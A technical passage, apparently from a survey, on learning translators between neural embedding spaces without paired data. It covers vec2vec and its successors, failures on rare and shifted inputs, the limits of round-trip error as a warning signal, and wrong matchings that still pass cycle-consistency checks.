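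Cosine similarity to the true target is a poor predictor of top-1 accuracy in these results. Translating from GTE to GTR, which builds on a different language model, gave an average similarity of 0.75 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.91. Translating from CLIP to GTE gave the same average similarity, but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 and a mean rank of 2,679. This is probably because text models' vectors have a large mean, which Dar puts at roughly 30 to 70% of the length of a typical vector.

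Top-1 accuracy can also hide bad failures. From GTE to E5, it was 0.99 but the mean rank was 5.19, so in the failures the right text must have been hundreds of places down the list on average.

Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With 50,000 vectors from GTE instead of a million, top-1 accuracy when translating into GTR was still 0.81, but with 10,000 it was 0.01.

Jha and colleagues could compute all these figures because they had both models and could make matched pairs for testing. Their tables don't report round-trip errors, so they don't show whether the better translators also had smaller round-trip errors.

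### Removing one loss at a time

Jha and colleagues also trained GTE-to-GTR translators with parts of the method missing:

| Version | Cosine similarity | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| Without the pairwise-geometry loss | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| Without the round-trip loss | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Without either of these | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
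| Without discriminators on the backbone's output | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| All losses, but untuned settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Training on the round-trip loss does not guarantee a working translator. The translator in the second row trained on the round-trip loss, the reconstruction loss and all four discriminators, but its rankings were still no better than chance. The translator in the last row had every loss and also failed, only because nobody had tuned its settings.

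The third row suggests that vec2vec also needs the round-trip loss, but this evidence is weaker. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues used the full method to train 15 translators between unrelated models from different random starts. Only three reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.80 in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The paper mentions 25 fully trained translators, one for each reported result, so each row of the table probably comes from a single run. If the full method often fails, one failure without the round-trip loss might be bad luck. The first conclusion still holds, because a single failure with the loss in place is enough to show that the loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

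### Successors that drop the round trip

Later work shows that a translator can be learned without any round-trip loss. Dar's mini-vec2vec has no discriminators either, and its translator is a single matrix:

1. Subtract each collection's mean and rescale all vectors to length 1.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters. Match A's clusters to B's so that clusters that are similar in A correspond to clusters that are similar in B. Repeat this 30 times, because any one attempt may go wrong.
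3. Describe each vector by its similarities to the matched cluster centers. Pair each of A's vectors with the average of the 50 vectors in B that have the most similar descriptions.
4. Fit a rotation to these makeshift pairs.
5. Translate A's vectors with the rotation, pair them with their new nearest neighbors in B, and refit. Repeat up to 100 times, then make one last correction with new clusters.

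Dar used about 26,000 texts per model and reached top-1 accuracies between 0.96 and 1.00 on the same 20 pairs. On vec2vec's weakest pair, E5 to GTR, accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.96. A run of Dar's method takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. So vec2vec may need the round-trip loss, but the problem can be solved without it.

Dar's results also show that a translator of this kind can do almost perfectly on a round trip and still predict B's vectors quite inaccurately. Because the matrix is close to a rotation, its transpose would return nearly every vector to where it started. Yet the translations from GTE to GTR had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 to their targets after the means were subtracted. Even with the best overall scaling, they would explain only about 27% of the variance (0.52 squared). The translator was still very good for search,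 ranking the right text first 98% of the time.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, search for the rotation directly, starting from a random one and adjusting it until A's vectors overlap with B's as much as possible. They score a rotation R by averaging exp(−θ²/2σ²) over every pairing of a vector from A with one from B, where θ is the angle between the two after R is applied to A's vector. The width σ starts large, so that only the overall shapes of the two sets matter, and then shrinks until the score depends on close neighbors.

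They tested the rotations by feeding translated vectors into the second network and measuring how accurately it classified the images. Accuracy was 96.6% on handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted on matched pairs. On photographs, it was 72.8% compared with 73.5% for ten classes, and 31.2% compared with 34.5% for a hundred. Both networks seem to have received the same 1,024 images, so each vector had a match in the other set, which makes the task easier than vec2vec's. For CLIP and word vectors, the method often still needed some known pairs.

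Image translation has moved in the same direction. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge*, Liu, Petersen and colleagues (2026) train a separate image generator for each collection and connect the generators through a fixed vision model, without a discriminator or a round trip. When they translated MRI scans into CT scans, the results had a structural similarity of 0.810 to the real CT scans, compared with 0.657 for CycleGAN (1 is a perfect match).

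### How far the shared geometry extends

All these methods for vectors assume that the two networks arrange the same inputs in roughly the same shape. This is a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, give reasons to doubt that models share the whole shape of their spaces. They measured the distances between the same texts in a model from Mistral and one from OpenAI. The two models' distances had a correlation above 0.8 on one dataset for texts that were close together, but the correlation fell to about zero for texts far apart. They argue that no single map for the whole space is reliable, particularly when the two collections cover partly different material. Their method starts from 15 to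 30 known pairs and locates other vectors by their distances to these. With 15 pairs, it found over 90% of the true matches in a collection of financial texts.

This is compatible with Dar's results, since a rotation that explains a quarter of the variance may still be accurate enough to distinguish texts. But it means high retrieval scores are weak evidence for a common geometry.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) derives conditions under which two models' representations must be the same up to a rotation. For models trained to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, this holds if both models' views relate the same states of the world. If the two views are only corrupted copies of one observation, a model may use some of its dimensions for details specific to its own kind of data, and no rotation can align those dimensions. Knowing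 how two networks were trained therefore gives some idea of whether an unpaired method could work.

### Choosing a run without pairs

Because vec2vec is unstable, Jha and colleagues keep the best of several initializations. They don't say how they identify the best one, but in their stability test they count successes by top-1 accuracy, which requires matched pairs. An attacker with a leaked database doesn't have these pairs and has to choose in some other way.

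The round-trip error is useful for discarding runs that have collapsed, but much less useful for ranking the rest, since training has pushed it down in all of them. The proof by Dhimoila and colleagues implies that a correct linear translator and a scrambled one can have the same round-trip error, and any rotation has zero error when its transpose is the return map.

*Paired by the Teacher* (2025) notes that earlier work on generating text without paired examples chose among saved versions of a model by round-trip quality, reconstruction loss or discriminator score, and it describes these measures as correlating well with true quality. That may well hold for successive versions of one model that is already approaching a correct solution. The correlation is weaker support for using these measures to choose among separate vec2vec runs, which may have learned entirely different matchings.

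There is better evidence for using a score of geometric fit. Narayanaswamy and colleagues keep the result with the highest overlap score from 50 random starts, and they checked whether that score predicts classification accuracy. With σ around 0.2, accuracy rose strongly with the score among high-scoring rotations. With larger σ, a high score was necessary for good accuracy but did not guarantee it. It is therefore better to compare runs by how closely individual vectors coincide, because a wrong rotation can still match the overall shape. However, the recommended settings came from experiments judged by classification accuracy, so labels had some influence on the procedure.

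With additional networks, the user can also choose among candidate translators by how well they agree around loops. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* applies this method to brain scans of eight people. The researchers used mini-vec2vec to fit ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people, then chose among them without matched photographs. On 515 held-out photographs that all eight people had seen, the chosen rotations ranked the correct photograph first 78% of the time, compared with 88% for rotations fitted on matched pairs.

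Loops are even more useful to someone who can run B and another public model, C, because they can fit the map from B to C on matched pairs. They then learn A-to-B and A-to-C translators without pairs and compare the direct route from A to C with the route through B. Because the B-to-C map is known to be good, it can't cancel an error in the A-to-B translator. A wrong matching passes only if both unpaired fits made the same mistake, which is possible when A's geometry is nearly symmetrical but otherwise unlikely.

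This comparison has to come before any step that forces the maps to agree. In the brain study, the researchers next averaged each rotation with the transpose of its return rotation, which makes every two-way trip exact. They then fitted all the rotations into one common space, and accuracy rose to 82%. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) builds such a common space from the start because separately fitted maps often disagree around loops. A common space can improve the translations, but it also makes every loop close by construction.

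The user can also rehearse by treating C as the unknown model, learning C-to-B translators without pairs, and then using matched pairs to see which score would have picked the best run. Rehearsal can also guide the choice of training settings, which in vec2vec mattered as much as any of the losses. But settings that work for one pair of models may fail for another. Dar had to use 30 clusters instead of 20 for GTE and GTR because the method often settled on a worse solution.

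The best option is to find a few matched pairs. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), which connects models of other kinds of data to a language model, uses ten pairs to fit its one linear map. Ten are also enough to tell a run that worked from one that failed. With 8,192 candidates, a translator performing at chance has a probability of about 0.001 of getting even one of ten held-out pairs right, while one as good as the full GTE-to-GTR translator would get about nine. Telling a run with an accuracy of 0.82 from one with 0.91 would probably take a hundred pairs or more.

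## Testing rare and shifted inputs

A translator can work well on typical inputs and fail completely on unusual ones. *Rare inputs* are of kinds that hardly occurred in the fitting data. *Shifted inputs* come from a different distribution, such as medical records given to a translator fitted on Wikipedia text. Average performance on ordinary test data is a poor measure of how well the translator handles either type, because rare inputs barely affect the average and shifted inputs aren't in the data.

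### Why an average hides rare failures

Suppose that ordinary inputs have a round-trip error of 0.02 and one input in 1,000 has an error of 1.0. The mean error is then 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 1.0, or about 0.021. The mean would be about the same if the error on every input rose from 0.02 by 5%, which would cause little concern.

The test set may also contain no failures. If one input in 1,000 fails, the probability that n random inputs include no failures is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 inputs. It takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By the same calculation, if n random inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

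High quantiles are more sensitive to rare failures than the mean, but only if they are high enough to reach those failures. In this example, failures make up only 0.1% of inputs, so the 99th percentile is still 0.02. The 99.9th percentile falls on the boundary and could be 0.02 in one sample and 1.0 in the next. It is safer to report several quantiles and the maximum, and to look at the inputs with the largest errors.

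Searching for rare inputs is more efficient than sampling at random. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a wolf, a random sample needs about 50,000 photographs to include 50 wolves, but an evaluator can search for 50 pictures of wolves directly. If the round trip turns half of all wolves into dogs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five wolf photographs will show the error. The evaluator should report the error for each group separately.

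The fraction of variance explained depends on which mean serves as the baseline. If the round trip returns the same average wolf for every wolf, it explains much of the variance around the mean of all animals, because it returns a wolf each time. But it explains none of the variance around the mean of the wolves, because it loses all the differences between individual wolves. Both figures are worth reporting.

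### Contrast pairs

Even within a group, a translation can lose a distinction and still have a small error, because the difference between, say, a dog and a wolf may be a very small part of the whole vector.

A *contrast pair* tests for this directly. It consists of two inputs that differ only in the distinction of interest, such as the same photograph with the animal replaced, or the same prescription with a dose of 5 mg in one version and 50 mg in the other. Let d = x₁ − x₂ be the difference between A's two vectors, and let d′ = G(F(x₁)) − G(F(x₂)) be the difference after the round trip. The share of the separation that returns is

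s = (d′ · d) / ‖d‖².

If s is 1, the round trip preserved the full separation along its original direction. If s is 0, it preserved none of the separation along that direction, and if s is negative, the two inputs swapped sides. Comparing only the lengths of d and d′ is not enough, because the two inputs' representations could return just as far apart but differ in something unrelated to dogs and wolves.

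A single pair is weak evidence because replacing the animal may also change the fur color or the lighting. If the round trip preserves those differences, s can be fairly high even though the difference between dogs and wolves is lost. The evaluator should make pairs in several ways and report the spread of s as well as its average. An average of 0.5 could mean that every pair kept half of its separation, or that half of the pairs kept all of it and the rest lost it. If matched pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are available, the same formula can compare F(x₁) − F(x₂) with y₁ − y₂, which tests the translation rather than only the round trip.

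For affine translators, we can calculate which differences shrink most. If F(x) = xP + b and G(y) = yQ + c, the constants cancel, so the round trip turns a difference d between two inputs into d′ = dPQ, wherever the pair lies in the space. A singular value decomposition of PQ gives the directions that shrink most, and the evaluator can check which real distinctions lie along them.

Nonlinear translators may collapse a distinction in one region and preserve it elsewhere, so the evaluator has to search among real inputs:

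1. Send, say, 10,000 held-out inputs on the round trip. They form about 50 million pairs.
2. For each returned vector, find its nearest neighbors among the other returned vectors.
3. Check how far apart the originals were, leaving out pairs that were nearly identical to begin with.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by ‖d′‖/‖d‖, with the smallest first.
5. Look for what the worst pairs have in common, then build new contrast pairs of that kind and test them.

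The last step, testing new pairs, matters because the worst of 50 million pairs will look bad partly by chance, especially if the translators are random. If most of the worst pairs consist of a dog and a wolf, testing 50 new dog-and-wolf pairs will show whether the translators really confuse the two.

### vec2vec on tweets and medical records

Tests of vec2vec, which learns to translate between text models without matched examples, show how differently the usual measures respond to a shift. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on passages from Natural Questions, then applied them to tweets and hospital records. The results for translating from GTR to E5 were:

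| Test texts | Cosine similarity | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 | 8,192 |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 0.53 | 13.38 | 800 |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 | 8,192 |

The translator almost never identified the right medical record, even though its cosine similarity on medical records was almost as high as on familiar text and higher than on tweets. These one-way scores compare F's output with E5's own vector for the same text. They show which measures respond to the shift when the right answer is known, but not whether the round-trip error would have risen.

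Cosine similarity is uninformative here because E5's vectors for medical records are all much alike. Jha and colleagues also tried a baseline that outputs weighted averages of real E5 vectors. On the medical records, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.93 to the right targets, even though its matching was no better than chance, with a mean rank of 4,010.

Similar candidates also make retrieval harder, but the results for GTE and E5 suggest that much of the low top-1 accuracy comes from the translator losing information that distinguishes the records. These two models are so closely related that GTE's vectors retrieved the right medical record 98% of the time without any translation. After translation by vec2vec, they retrieved it only 54% of the time, compared with 99% on familiar text.

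High accuracy on familiar text did not predict high accuracy on medical records. Translations from Granite, an IBM text model, into GTR and Stella had top-1 accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98 on familiar text, but 0.60 and 0.13 on medical records. Across the 14 pairs of unrelated models, accuracy on the records ranged from 0.01 to 0.60, and half the pairs scored 0.12 or less.

Translated vectors can lose useful information even when retrieval is perfect. When Jha and colleagues translated the records' vectors from GTE to Stella, top-1 accuracy stayed at 1.00. They also tried to identify the diseases in each record by comparing its vector with Stella's vectors for disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 96% of records with Stella's own vectors, but for only 68% with the translated ones. The figure for GTE's untranslated vectors was 83%.

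Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe vec2vec as robust to shifted inputs, citing its high similarities and low ranks. Even its worst mean rank, 1,414, is far better than the 4,096 expected by chance. Beating chance is a reasonable standard for an attacker who wants to learn anything at all from a leaked database, but the GTR-to-E5 translator fails on medical records for someone who needs F(x) to replace E5's own vector.

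### Does the round-trip error give a warning?

In practice the correct target is often unknown, so it would be useful if the round-trip error rose whenever an input was unfamiliar. Most of the evidence comes from imaging. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, studied a network that sharpens blurred photographs. Their return map was the blurring process, which they knew exactly. They sharpened and re-blurred each photograph five times and recorded how much it changed from one cycle to the next. From these changes they calculated five numbers, including the ordinary round-trip error of the first cycle, and a small classifier used them to separate clean inputs from noisy ones.

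The classifier was trained on Gaussian noise, which makes a picture grainy, and was also tested on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier's input | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Accuracy, salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| All five numbers | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| First round-trip error only | 60.0% | 63.5% |
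| The sharpened image (a much larger network) | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The classifier based on the single round-trip error scored every image with salt-and-pepper noise higher than every clean image, so a better threshold would have separated them perfectly. Its accuracy understated this because the threshold was set using data with Gaussian noise and didn't suit salt-and-pepper noise. When round-trip error is used as an alarm, it therefore helps to check how well it ranks inputs as well as how often the alarm is right.

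The method also detected unfamiliar subjects. Applied to a network that enlarges anime pictures, it flagged 97.1% of microscope images and 89.1% of photographs of faces, although its classifier had learned only from noisy anime. For networks specialized in microscope images and faces, accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was lower, at 74.3% and 80.9%.

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, which also applies to translators. Suppose the round trip from B to A and back leaves B's true vector y unchanged, so that F(G(y)) = y. Suppose also that, near y, the round trip multiplies the distance between any two vectors by at most L, where L is less than 1. If F(x) is a distance e from y, the round trip takes it to within Le of y. The round trip therefore moves F(x) by at least (1 − L)e, so a large translation error must produce a large round-trip error.

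The two assumptions cannot both hold if the trip also leaves another nearby real vector y′ unchanged, because it would have to keep y and y′ where they are while bringing them closer together. So the argument covers errors that move F(x) away from all of B's real vectors, as blur and noise might, but not errors that turn it into the vector of some other input. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that their method may miss errors that look exactly like real images. The argument also doesn't cover rotations, because they don't shrink distances.

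The return map in these experiments was a known physical process, but AQuA uses learned networks in both directions. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how AQuA checks networks that turn microscope images of unstained tissue into images that look chemically stained. After five cycles, a trained classifier judged whether a stained image was acceptable. The classifier was right for 99.8% of about 2,100 images of kidney tissue and 97.8% of about 2,400 images of lung tissue. A single cycle gave worse results.

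However, the unacceptable images in this test came from staining networks whose training had stopped too early, and the acceptable ones came from fully trained networks. The test shows that AQuA can distinguish good translators from bad ones, but it does not measure how well AQuA finds the occasional errors of a good translator. In the only reported case where AQuA accepted an image that pathologists judged bad, the image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in the training data. This is only one case, but a warning would be most useful for inputs of this kind.

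*Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) tested individual images against known targets and found that the plain round-trip error was a poor guide to their quality. The researchers trained CycleGAN translators for four stains of breast tissue, with ten random starts each. Their score measures how much the average quality of the remaining images improves as a user discards those with the worst warning signs. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding with perfect knowledge of quality scores 100. The round-trip error scored between −4.1 and 8.6.

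A distance-based method scored between 51.0 and 69.3. It stores the activations of one of the translator's layers for images the translator handled well, then measures how far a new image's activations are from the nearest stored ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Oh and colleagues used known targets to tune the distance method for each translator. They also used only one cycle for the round trip, and CycleGAN's training had already reduced the round-trip error. The results are strong evidence against relying on the plain round-trip error of such a translator, but they don't rule out a trained classifier that uses several cycles.

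Oh and colleagues also distinguish unfamiliar inputs from bad translations. Their translators handled many corrupted images almost as well as clean ones, and sometimes failed on ordinary images. A check that detects every shifted input may therefore be poor at detecting wrong translations, so the evaluator has to test the two abilities separately.

In industrial inspection, a round trip can expose an error that a network makes with high confidence. *Cycle-Consistency Uncertainty Estimation for Visual Prompting based One-Shot Defect Segmentation* (2024) describes a network that receives one picture with a marked defect and marks the same kind of defect in a second picture. The check then gives the network the second picture and its predicted mark as the example, and the network marks the defect in the first. For one picture of a cable, the network's confidence was 0.977, but the returned mark's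 overlap with the original was only 0.048 out of 1, so the system discarded the prediction.

Evidence from text is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that round-trip scores based on meaning agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested the round trip on 3,000 passages translated from Pali into English. Reviewing the 20% of passages that lost most of their wording on the way back would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. Using a score based mainly on how unfamiliar the source passage was would have caught 71.0%, and adding the round trip raised this only to 72.5%. As in the tissue study, comparison with known examples was more useful than the round trip. The sample had an unusually high share of risky passages,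 so these rates may not hold for ordinary ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs that return intact

Round-trip checks can miss unfamiliar inputs for the same reason that autoencoders can. Many systems flag data as abnormal when an autoencoder reconstructs it with a large error. But *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from all the training data.

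The linear case is the simplest. Suppose the round trip keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and drops the rest. We can write any vector, measured from the mean, as p + q, where p lies in the subspace and q is at right angles to it. The round trip returns p, so the error is the length of q. Because the error doesn't depend on p, a vector whose p is 1,000 times longer than any in the training data still comes back exactly if its q is zero. If the translators are rotations between spaces of equal size, q is always zero, so the check can't flag any input.

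Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way outside their training data. Many consist of units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Far enough out in a given direction, no more units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map and can return distant vectors almost unchanged. In small two-dimensional examples, Bouman and Heskes found areas well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. They also found low errors in the gap between two clusters.

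They then trained an autoencoder with two numbers in its middle layer on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. By searching the values of those two numbers, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any real training digit was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, they found a mixture of the two whose error was 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the real digits.

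Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, so the examples show that false passes are possible but not how often they occur. Some runs had no obvious problem, and in others the low-error areas disappeared after one round of training and reappeared after the next. A low error on an unusual input is also not always a mistake. One of the areas they found corresponded to a 1 drawn at an uncommon slant, which the autoencoder correctly treated as a normal digit.

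Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for false passes before relying on the error. With more than a few dimensions, the search starts from some vector and adjusts it step by step to lower its error while keeping it far from the training data. For a translator, adjusting the input to A is better than adjusting A's vector directly, because a direct search may find a vector that A never produces.

It also helps to measure how far x is from the vectors used for fitting, and how far F(x) is from B's real vectors. Bouman and Heskes warn that an abnormal input can end up close to normal ones after compression, so the distance in B alone is not enough.

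### False alarms from unusually long vectors

A cycle consistency check can also wrongly flag a vector only because it is far from the mean. Separately fitted linear translators shrink every vector slightly towards the mean. Where the correlation between the two networks is 0.95, the round trip preserves about 90% of a vector's distance from the mean, so the error is about 10% of that distance. A vector three times as far from the mean as usual therefore has three times the error, or nine times the squared error, even though the translators shrink it by the same proportion as any other vector.

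Vectors close to the mean have the reverse problem. If a vector is a tenth of the usual distance from the mean and the round trip loses all information about it, the error is also a tenth of the usual distance, about the same as for a typical vector that is translated well.

Dividing each error by the vector's distance from the mean corrects both problems in the linear case. But if the translators add noise, the division inflates the errors of short vectors, because it divides the same amount of noise by a smaller distance. Comparing each input with held-out inputs whose vectors have a similar length is more reliable. Many language models give the first token of a text a much longer vector than the others, so that position is worth reporting separately.

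The length of an activation vector can still carry useful information. When Oh and colleagues left it out of their distance method, the method's average score over all their tasks fell from 52.4 to 47.8. But the best weight for length varied widely, even between runs on the same task, so there is no general rule that long vectors are badly translated.

If failures are rare, most alarms will be false even when the test is good. Suppose one input in 1,000 fails and the alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of errors on ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, the alarm will go off for about 1,000 ordinary ones. If it also catches 80 of the 100 failures, only about 7% of the alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if a person can review 1,080 inputs, but not if the system discards every input that sets off the alarm.

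## Round trips that succeed with the wrong matching

F can translate some inputs incorrectly even when both round trips are perfect and the translations are perfectly realistic. From a correct pair of translators, we can usually build an incorrect pair that does equally well on both round trips and produces outputs that look just as much like real vectors from A and B. To tell the two pairs apart, we need to either know something about which inputs correspond or assume something about what a correct translator looks like.

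### How a relabelling cancels out

A *relabelling* T is an invertible map that exchanges A's representations among themselves without changing their distribution. If x is a random representation from A, T(x) has the same distribution as x. Suppose that F and G are correct, and define new translators

F′(x) = F(T(x)) and G′(y) = T⁻¹(G(y)).

1. The A-to-B-to-A trip gives T⁻¹(G(F(T(x)))). Because G undoes F, this equals T⁻¹(T(x)), which is x.
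2. The B-to-A-to-B trip gives F(T(T⁻¹(G(y)))). T and its inverse cancel, which leaves F(G(y)), exactly as before.
3. T(x) has the same distribution as x, so F′(x) has the same distribution as F(x). A discriminator that compares translations with B's real vectors sees no change.
4. T⁻¹ also preserves A's distribution, so the outputs of G′ look as real as those of G.

But F′(x) is the translation of T(x), not of x.

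For a small example, suppose that A and B both have the states cat, dog and wolf, and that T swaps cat and dog.

| Photograph | Share of photographs | Correct translators | Translators with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40% | cat → cat → cat | cat → **dog** → cat |
| Dog | 40% | dog → dog → dog | dog → **cat** → dog |
| Wolf | 20% | wolf → wolf → wolf | wolf → wolf → wolf |

B receives 40% cats, 40% dogs and 20% wolves whether or not T swaps cats and dogs. If cats made up 50% of the photographs and dogs 30%, the swap would reverse those shares in B, and a discriminator could detect the swap. Unequal frequencies can therefore expose swaps of whole categories, but T could still exchange all the dogs for an equally large share of the cats without changing the frequencies in B.

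A neural network might struggle to learn an exchange that splits the cats in two, but smooth relabellings also exist. If the values along one direction follow a bell curve with mean 10, T can reflect them around the mean, so that 13 becomes 7 and 7 becomes 13. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves that a continuous relabelling exists whenever the distribution has a continuous density that is positive throughout a region without holes.

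Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) made the argument early on, using handbags and shoes, in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. A translator could turn striped bags into checkered shoes and checkered bags into striped shoes, and the return translator could reverse both changes.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, also proved the converse. If two pairs of translators both have zero CycleGAN loss, exactly one relabelling turns the first pair into the second. We can compute it by translating with one pair and translating back with the other: T(x) = G(F′(x)). There are therefore as many zero-loss pairs as there are relabellings of A's distribution, including the one that leaves everything in place.

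The formula also suggests a way to check two training runs against each other with little compute. A researcher can translate A's vectors with the forward translator from one run and the return translator from the other. If the vectors end up far from where they started, the runs have learned different matchings and at least one is wrong. If they return to where they started, the runs agree, although they may share a mistake.

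A stricter threshold on the round-trip error doesn't help detect a wrong matching when the translators are imperfect. The B-to-A-to-B error is the same with or without T. The average A-to-B-to-A error is also the same if T is a rotation, and otherwise it grows by at most the largest factor by which T⁻¹ stretches distances.

### Does the round-trip term settle the matching?

Making a translation invertible doesn't ensure that it matches the right items, since F′ in the proof is exactly as invertible as F. People still claim that it does. In *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) correctly note that a discriminator can't determine which MR image belongs to a given CT image, but then write that the round-trip term "resolves this ambiguity" by making each translation approximately invertible.

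Their translated images somewhat resemble the real MR images, with an average structural similarity of 0.57. This is probably due partly to the translator's design, which adds the input image to the output and so tends to keep the anatomy in place. Zhang and colleagues also selected 111 pairs of images with similar structures, which leaves less room for gross mismatches. A translator between two neural networks can't start from a copy of its input in this way, because A's coordinates would be meaningless in B.

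Moriakov and colleagues showed that CycleGAN can learn a wrong matching in practice. They trained it to translate a set of handwritten digits into the same set, so the obvious solution was to copy each image. Their translator had no connections that passed the input directly to the output. A separate classifier showed that it tended to turn each digit consistently into a different one, for example 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

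They also translated between two types of brain MRI scan and then mirrored the outputs from left to right. Mirroring raised CycleGAN's loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the squared error against the true scans rose about sevenfold in one direction of translation and more than elevenfold in the other. Here the trained translators hadn't learned to mirror the scans, but the loss would have penalized mirroring only slightly.

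An extra penalty on changing the input, with a weight of 10, raised the loss of the mirrored outputs to five times that of the originals, but accuracy against the true scans improved only slightly. The penalty also does little to prevent swaps between similar items, because it grows with the distance that T moves them. It is useless for two networks whose coordinates mean different things.

### The motion experiment

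Brito and colleagues compared several training signals on human motion data for which they knew the correct matching. Each frame of a clip consisted of 263 numbers, including joint positions, joint rotations and velocities. One pathway into the model usually received all of these, and the other received the same data, a reordered copy or only part of it. In the hardest version, one pathway received only positions and the other only rotations. Each pathway had its own input and output layers around a shared encoder and decoder.

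The main comparison gave the second pathway the rotations and a few other features, 134 numbers in all. It had five training conditions:

- *Baseline.* Each pathway reconstructs its own input, and a penalty keeps its codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution.
- *Round trip.* In addition, the model decodes one pathway's code through the other pathway, encodes the result again, and pays a penalty if the code or the motion has changed.
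- *Distribution matching.* A penalty applies to differences between the two pathways' distributions of codes.
- *Discriminator.* A classifier tries to identify the pathway from the code, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
- *Matched clips.* The two codes for one clip have to be more similar to each other than to the codes for other clips.

The test was to find a clip's counterpart among the other pathway's codes, first by comparing the codes directly and then by using a linear comparison fitted to all the matched training clips. Random guessing succeeds 0.02% of the time. The ranges cover three training runs.

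| Training | Top-1 accuracy, direct | Top-1 accuracy, fitted comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16–1.64% | 95.8–96.3% |
| Round trip | 0.09–0.16% | 99.2–99.3% |
| Distribution matching | 0.23–2.85% | 97.1–97.7% |
| Discriminator | 12.6–44.1% | 96.6–97.4% |
| All matched clips | 100% | 100% |

Training on round trips made the relation between the pathways more regular. Even a fitted rotation, which is much less flexible, found 94 to 95% of the counterparts, compared with 79 to 83% for the baseline. But the two pathways' codes for the same frame were about as dissimilar as codes for unrelated frames.

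The motion in the middle of the trip got worse. When Brito and colleagues fed the second pathway's codes to the first pathway's decoder, the joints were on average 434 to 510 mm from their true positions, compared with 199 to 222 mm for the baseline. Round-trip training did reduce the error when the first pathway decoded its own codes, from about 43 mm to 33 mm.

This isn't a pure case of the relabelling problem, because the round-trip condition didn't require the intermediate motion to look real. The measured difference between the two pathways' code distributions was also three to five times the baseline's, so a good test of the distributions might have exposed the failure.

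Brito and colleagues cover the remaining case with a worked example in which the distributions match perfectly. It uses *signed permutations*, which reorder a vector's coordinates and may flip their signs. Ignoring the noise, suppose pathway 1 encodes a motion (p, q) as (p, q), while pathway 2 encodes it as (q, −p). Each decoder inverts its own encoder.

1. Pathway 1 encodes the motion (3, 1) as (3, 1).
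2. Pathway 2 decodes (3, 1) as the motion (−1, 3), which is wrong.
3. Pathway 2 encodes (−1, 3) as (3, 1).
4. Pathway 1 decodes (3, 1) as the motion (3, 1), and the round trip has succeeded.

If motions follow a standard normal distribution in every direction, both pathways also produce codes with that distribution. All the reconstruction, distribution and round-trip losses are then the same for every choice of signed permutations, with or without the noise. The losses therefore permit a wrong matching, but the trained model may not have learned one of this exact form, and a network with shared layers may not be able to represent every choice of permutations.

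### What a few matched pairs add

Direct accuracy was 62 to 76% with 16 matched clips, about 90% with 64, and above 99% with 1,024. The pairs helped more during training than afterwards. When Brito and colleagues instead used the same 64 clips to fit a rotation to the finished baseline model, accuracy was at most about 70%. That comparison favors training because training could use the pairs repeatedly.

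Retrieval improved much more than decoding. With 64 matched clips, the first pathway's decoder still made errors of 74 to 80 mm on the second pathway's codes, compared with 43 to 44 mm on the first pathway's codes. In one run, a further linear correction, fitted to frames from thousands of clips, reduced the error only from 74.2 to 72.5 mm. Using F(x) inside B therefore requires a test in B as well as a retrieval score.

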